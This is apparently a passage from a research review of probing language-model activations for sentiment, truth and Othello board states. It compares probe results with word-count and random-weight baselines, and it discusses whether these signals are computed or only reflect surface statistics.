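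Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the model was trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer.

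| Probe | Random weights | Trained Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Small neural network | 25.4% | 1.7% |

Even a network with random weights preserves enough information about the moves for a probe to cut its error almost in half, but a probe can recover nearly the whole board only from the trained network. Li and colleagues also changed the activations until the probe reported a different colour for one square, and this could make the model predict moves that fit the altered board.

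The poor linear result depended on the labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) used the same trained model and found that linear probes work well when the labels mark whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white. A linear probe may likewise fail on GPT-2 because of how its labels are defined, even if the model represents the relevant information linearly.

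Tigges and colleagues cite the Othello work as evidence that language models can infer hidden variables behind a text, and they treat sentiment as such a variable. A reviewer's opinion influences the words of the review, and the model infers the opinion from those words.

The comparison is looser than it seems. The colour of a square depends on the order of the moves, so no sum of scores for individual moves can give it. A sum of word scores can go a long way towards an opinion. If words are independent of one another once we know the reviewer's opinion, Bayes' rule gives

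log [P(positive | text) / P(negative | text)] = log [P(positive) / P(negative)] + Σ log [P(wᵢ | positive) / P(wᵢ | negative)]

This is the bag-of-words formula again, with a constant and one score per word, so counting words is one way to infer a hidden variable. Finding that GPT-2 represents the variable doesn't rule out that the model inferred it by counting words.

### What "surface statistics" can mean

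People who say that a probe detects only surface statistics may mean different things, and a test that refutes one of these claims may not refute the others.

| What the probe detects | Sentiment example | Truth example | Evidence that it detects more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word identity | The review contains "great" | The statement contains "France" | Success when every word is equally common in both classes |
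| Association between words | "Not bad" is a common phrase of praise | "Paris" and "France" often occur together | Success when association and the label conflict |
| A learned way of combining words | "Never" reverses the score of the next opinion word | "Not" reverses the score for a matching city and country | Success on constructions the model has rarely or never seen |
| The property itself | What the writer thinks of the film | Whether the statement is true | No single test |

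Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models represent surface features. A probe that relies on these features may be accurate on a narrow dataset but is unlikely to work on other kinds of text. Models of intermediate size might represent something like "close association", which links Beijing to China without representing whether a given statement about Beijing is true. Only large models would represent truth more generally. Marks and Tegmark's evidence comes from models with at least 7 billion parameters, so applying this suggestion to GPT-2 is an extrapolation.

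A learned way of combining words is hard to distinguish from a representation of the property itself, because a long enough list of rules can imitate any behaviour on a finite test. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping of a world that is ideally a homomorphism, meaning it preserves the structure of what it represents. For truth, this would require the signal to change whenever the truth value does, for example when someone adds "not" or joins a true statement to a false one with "and". A model could do this for some constructions but not others, so the answer may be a matter of degree.

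### How much the words already give away

*How High Is 0.6?* offers a way to measure part of this. It compares a probe's score with a floor, the best score possible from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, the best score possible from the whole input:

share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A linear probe for sentiment in GPT-2 small was 87.5% accurate on the Treebank, and a classifier using word-pair counts was 83.1% accurate. If the ceiling is 100%, the probe covers 4.4 of the remaining 16.9 points, or 26%. If the ceiling is instead the 91.4% that GPT-2 small reached after fine-tuning, the probe covers 53% of the remaining points. Either way, word-pair counts are enough to get most of the probe's accuracy.

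By this measure, the evidence for a computed representation looks stronger for truth. For most of the truth datasets in the same paper, the wording alone predicts the label little better than chance, so a high probe score on them can't come from words that happen to be more common in true statements.

A low baseline score rules out only word identity as the explanation for a probe's accuracy. A baseline classifier trained on a few thousand labelled sentences can't learn that "Lyon" and "France" often occur together, but GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text and can. A probe on GPT-2 could therefore beat the baseline by using those associations, even if the model doesn't represent whether a statement is true. A fairer baseline for truth would include how often the words occur together in the model's training data.

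### Truth probes on altered text

If a model represents truth itself, the signal should survive changes of wording that keep the meaning. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this with ten models of 1 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. They started with simple true and false statements and with question-answer pairs from three benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Then they altered the text in several ways:

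- between one and five typing errors per statement
- stray punctuation marks, as often as every five characters
- unusual word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- machine translation into French and Spanish
- negation, with the labels reversed to match

Training new probes on each altered version makes this test more informative than most studies of how well a truth probe transfers. An old probe may fail on new text only because the signal lies along another direction, but if a newly trained probe also fails, the information is harder to read from that layer.

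Probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had AUCs of at least 0.96 on the simple statements before the text was altered. The AUC fell as the altered text became less familiar to the model, measured by perplexity. Translation lowered the AUC more than its perplexity would predict. The slopes below show how quickly the AUC of a neural-network probe fell as perplexity rose, with more negative values meaning a faster fall.

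| Instruction-tuned model | Simple statements | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.71 ± 0.06 | −0.47 ± 0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.45 ± 0.08 | −1.30 ± 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 ± 0.07 | −1.76 ± 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 ± 0.34 | −5.30 ± 1.54 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 ± 0.07 | 0.29 ± 0.29 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that truth representations depend on how closely a statement resembles the training data, regardless of the model. Most of their results support this, but none of the four slopes for Gemma-3-4B is clearly different from zero. The size of the slopes is also hard to interpret, because the paper calls them standardised but some fall outside the range −1 to 1, which is impossible for a fully standardised slope with one predictor.

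The 70B model has the steepest slopes, so the results don't show that smaller models rely more on wording. For Llama-3.2-1B, the AUC was only 0.59 on the unaltered statements, compared with 0.94 for the 3B model. The researchers left the 1B model out of their comparison of sizes because its AUC had so little room to fall. But its slope on simple statements is steeper than those of the 3B and 8B models, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports an AUC of 0.831 for a linear probe on Llama-3.2-1B with different statements, so the 0.59 may be due more to the probe or the data than to the model's size.

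Those who think models compute truth can reply that the altered text contains less information. A few typos can make a city's name unrecognisable, and then no model could judge the statement reliably. *How High Is 0.6?* gives an example of this problem in small transformers trained on a statistical task. When the data changed, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best possible score fell too. The probe's share of the headroom was 78% before the change and 82% after, so the representation hadn't got worse.

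The choice of layer also puts the altered statements at a disadvantage. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer for the original statements and used it for every altered version. If a model needs more layers to process a misspelled name, the truth signal might appear in a later layer than the one they tested.

The poor results on French are harder to attribute to lost information, because a good translation preserves it. A model with one truth signal for all wordings should do better on French, unless it reads French poorly. The study is therefore good evidence against a truth signal independent of wording. It is weaker evidence on whether the model computes the signal, because a computation can also depend on familiar input. After retraining, negation had no effect on the probes' AUC, so the probes could at least use information about the statement that remained after "not" was added.

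### Many directions that work

Another argument for surface statistics is that truth probes are too easy to find. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in 2022 as a way to find a truth direction without labels. It gives the model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trains a linear probe to minimise

(p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

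The first term penalises the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is true. The second penalises it when both probabilities are close to 0.5.

A later reanalysis applied CCS to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, and to GPT-J. Untrained probes with random weights averaged about 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. Labels decide which end of a CCS probe counts as "true", which raises chance accuracy somewhat above 50%, but not to 75%. The reanalysis also found more than 20 probes, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, that were about equally accurate.

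Finding 20 unrelated directions that all seem to represent truth doesn't show that none of them does. For example, suppose true statements give states close to (1,1) and false ones give states close to (−1,−1). The first number separates them perfectly, and so does the second, although the two axes are at right angles. Both detect the same difference, which lies along (1,1). When two groups are far apart compared with their spread, many directions will separate them.

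Removing the difference between the class means from the activations reduced the accuracy of new linear probes to about 50%, as it would in the example. This is weaker evidence for a single truth feature than it seems, because once both classes have the same mean, a linear probe usually can't do much better than chance, however many separate features originally distinguished them.

The reanalysis does show that a high score is weak evidence of which feature a probe has found. This applies to GPT-2's sentiment directions too. Two directions 43 degrees apart can both classify words well, and we can't tell from their accuracy whether either one represents opinion, association or the words themselves.

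### Evidence for computation

Probes find sentiment and truth information that the embedding of the current word could not supply, which is evidence that the models compute it from context. In GPT-2 small, the sentiment score at "fail" changes sign after "never", and Pythia-2.8b stores sentiment at commas, which have none of their own. Truth probes can also succeed at a final full stop, where the embeddings contain no information about whether the statement is true.

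Copying could still produce the signals at commas and full stops, and stored word pairs could produce the reversals. The mood stories are better evidence of computation because Pythia-2.8b has to connect a preference with the right person, and neither copying nor stored word pairs would be enough for that.

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini fitted a separate truth axis for each type of fact, such as continents or native languages, and measured the angles between the axes in each of 14 small models. The pattern of angles was similar to some extent in all 91 pairs of models, with an average similarity of 0.798 after correction for measurement error. There was no pattern at the embedding layer.

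The signal is absent at the embeddings because of the method, since every sentence ends with the same full stop. The agreement between models doesn't favour computation over surface statistics, because the models learned from similar web text and would also share its patterns of association.

Vicidomini also looked at the feed-forward layers that weaken the truth signal after its peak. Removing the part of their output along the truth axis made truth easier for a probe to read in 17 of 18 tests, while removing a random direction changed nothing. This identifies where the signal weakens, but a probe's score doesn't show that the models use the signal.

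Interventions show that the sentiment direction affects a model's output. Patching it changes the sentiment prediction in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4b, and removing it from Pythia-2.8b lowers accuracy. These results leave open how the model computes sentiment, because patching, ablation and steering would also work very well on a model that simply added up word scores along one direction and based its prediction on the total.

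The Othello intervention is more informative because its effect is more specific. Changing one square should make some moves legal and others illegal, in a pattern determined by the rules and the rest of the board. A general push towards "positive" or "true" has no such pattern, and no intervention on sentiment or truth in GPT-2 has had an effect nearly as specific. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as striking evidence of an internal board.

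### Networks without learned structure

A random-weight baseline runs the same probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights, to show how well a probe can do when the network has learned nothing. Such a network still gives different words different vectors and mixes information between tokens, which is why probes on the untrained Othello model did so well.

A shuffled-weight baseline rearranges the numbers within each weight matrix of the trained network. This keeps the same values but destroys the structure learned in training. It addresses the objection that random weights might be unrealistically large or small.

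Either baseline can show that a probe's success depends on training, but not whether the probe detects truth or association, because an untrained network has learned no associations either. For sentiment, the usual version, which randomises the embeddings too, is also too easy to beat. With random embeddings, a probe trained on "superb" should not generalise to "wonderful", whereas in GPT-2 the two embeddings may already be similar. Researchers can test what the layers add by keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the rest, as Hewitt and Liang did with ELMo.

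*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, an online discussion of experiments on LLaMA-2-13B, describes a test of probes on the model with its weights shuffled. Each statement began with "Alice:" or "Bob:" and said that a city was or was not in some country. In the shuffled network, probes could still detect which name the statement began with and whether it contained "not", but not whether it was true.

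The probes' accuracy on truth was below 50%, though it should be about 50% if the network contains no information. The discussion traces this to how the researchers split a small, balanced dataset. Suppose "India" appears in ten statements, five true and five false. If eight go into the training set and five of those are true, the two left for testing are both false. A probe that has learned to answer "true" for India gets both wrong. Studies of GPT-2 with a few hundred balanced sentences could have the same problem.

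More surprisingly, a linear probe on the trained network could tell almost perfectly whether a statement either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. Computing this relation, called exclusive or (XOR), has no obvious use in predicting text. Probes on the shuffled network did no better than the 75% accuracy they could get by detecting whether *at least* one of the two conditions held.

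Truth under negation has the same form. A statement about which country a city is in is true if the country is correct or the statement contains "not", but not both. A probe that handles negated statements could therefore be detecting a by-product of the model's processing that the model may never use, like the combination of "Alice" and "not". The effect may be weaker in small models. In Pythia-70M, one participant in the discussion found accuracy above 75% only in the last layer, at training step 16,000.

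Few probing studies at GPT-2's scale report results from untrained models as a baseline. Tamoyan and colleagues found that a probe on an untrained Pythia-1.4B did no better than always giving the more common answer, but their probe predicted whether the model would recall a fact, not whether a finished statement was true. For sentiment, Tigges and colleagues used a random direction in the trained model as their main control, which tests whether the chosen direction is special but not whether the signal depends on training.

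### Both computed and statistical

The toy transformer shows that a truth representation can be computed and also reflect surface statistics. Its truth signal is statistical because "true" in its language means only that an attribute is the one usually paired with the subject. The model also computes this signal, since a linear probe can find it only after the model has combined the subject and attribute tokens and normalised the result.

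A signal can be both computed and statistical, since "computed" describes how it arises from the input and "statistical" describes what the model learned it from. Every signal in GPT-2 is statistical, because GPT-2 learned only from text. A more useful question is whether a signal tracks particular words, their associations, or the actual sentiment or truth of the text. Answering it requires inputs for which these three would predict different results.

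The table lists the tests relevant to this question in models of up to about 3 billion parameters. A dash means there seems to be no published result.

| Test | Sentiment | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on held-out text | GPT-2 small: 87.5% on the Treebank | GPT-2 XL: 62.9% on BoolQ, 63.5% on CREAK, 78.8% on SciQ |
| Comparison with a classifier that uses only the words | GPT-2 small: probe 4.4 points better than word pairs | — |
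| Comparison with the embeddings | GPT-2 small: 83.3% of held-out verbs correct at the embeddings, 100% from layer 1 | Six newer small models, no final full stop: average AUC of 0.534 at the embeddings |
| Random labels | — | Qwen2.5-1.5B: AUC of 0.938 with real labels, 0.588 on average with shuffled ones |
| Random or shuffled weights | — | Pythia-1.4B: no better than the majority answer, for recall only |
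| Negation | GPT-2 small: 78% to 100% of 27 word scores change sign, depending on the method | Qwen2.5-1.5B: AUC falls from 0.981 to 0.079 for a direction found on affirmative sentences |
| Altered wording | Pythia-1.4b: plausible scores on French text, judged by eye | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct: AUC of 0.94 on the original text, lower on less familiar wording |
| Signal at a neutral token | Pythia-2.8b: removing the direction at commas lowers accuracy from 100% to 82% | Qwen2.5-1.5B: AUC of 0.792 at the full stop on CounterFact |
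| Patching one direction | GPT-2 small: 58.3% of toy verdicts flip; Pythia-1.4b: 53.5% on the Treebank | — |
| Removing one direction everywhere | Pythia-2.8b: accuracy falls from 100% to 62% on the Treebank | — |
| Steering | GPT-2 small: text becomes more negative, from one prompt | None for GPT-2 or Pythia |
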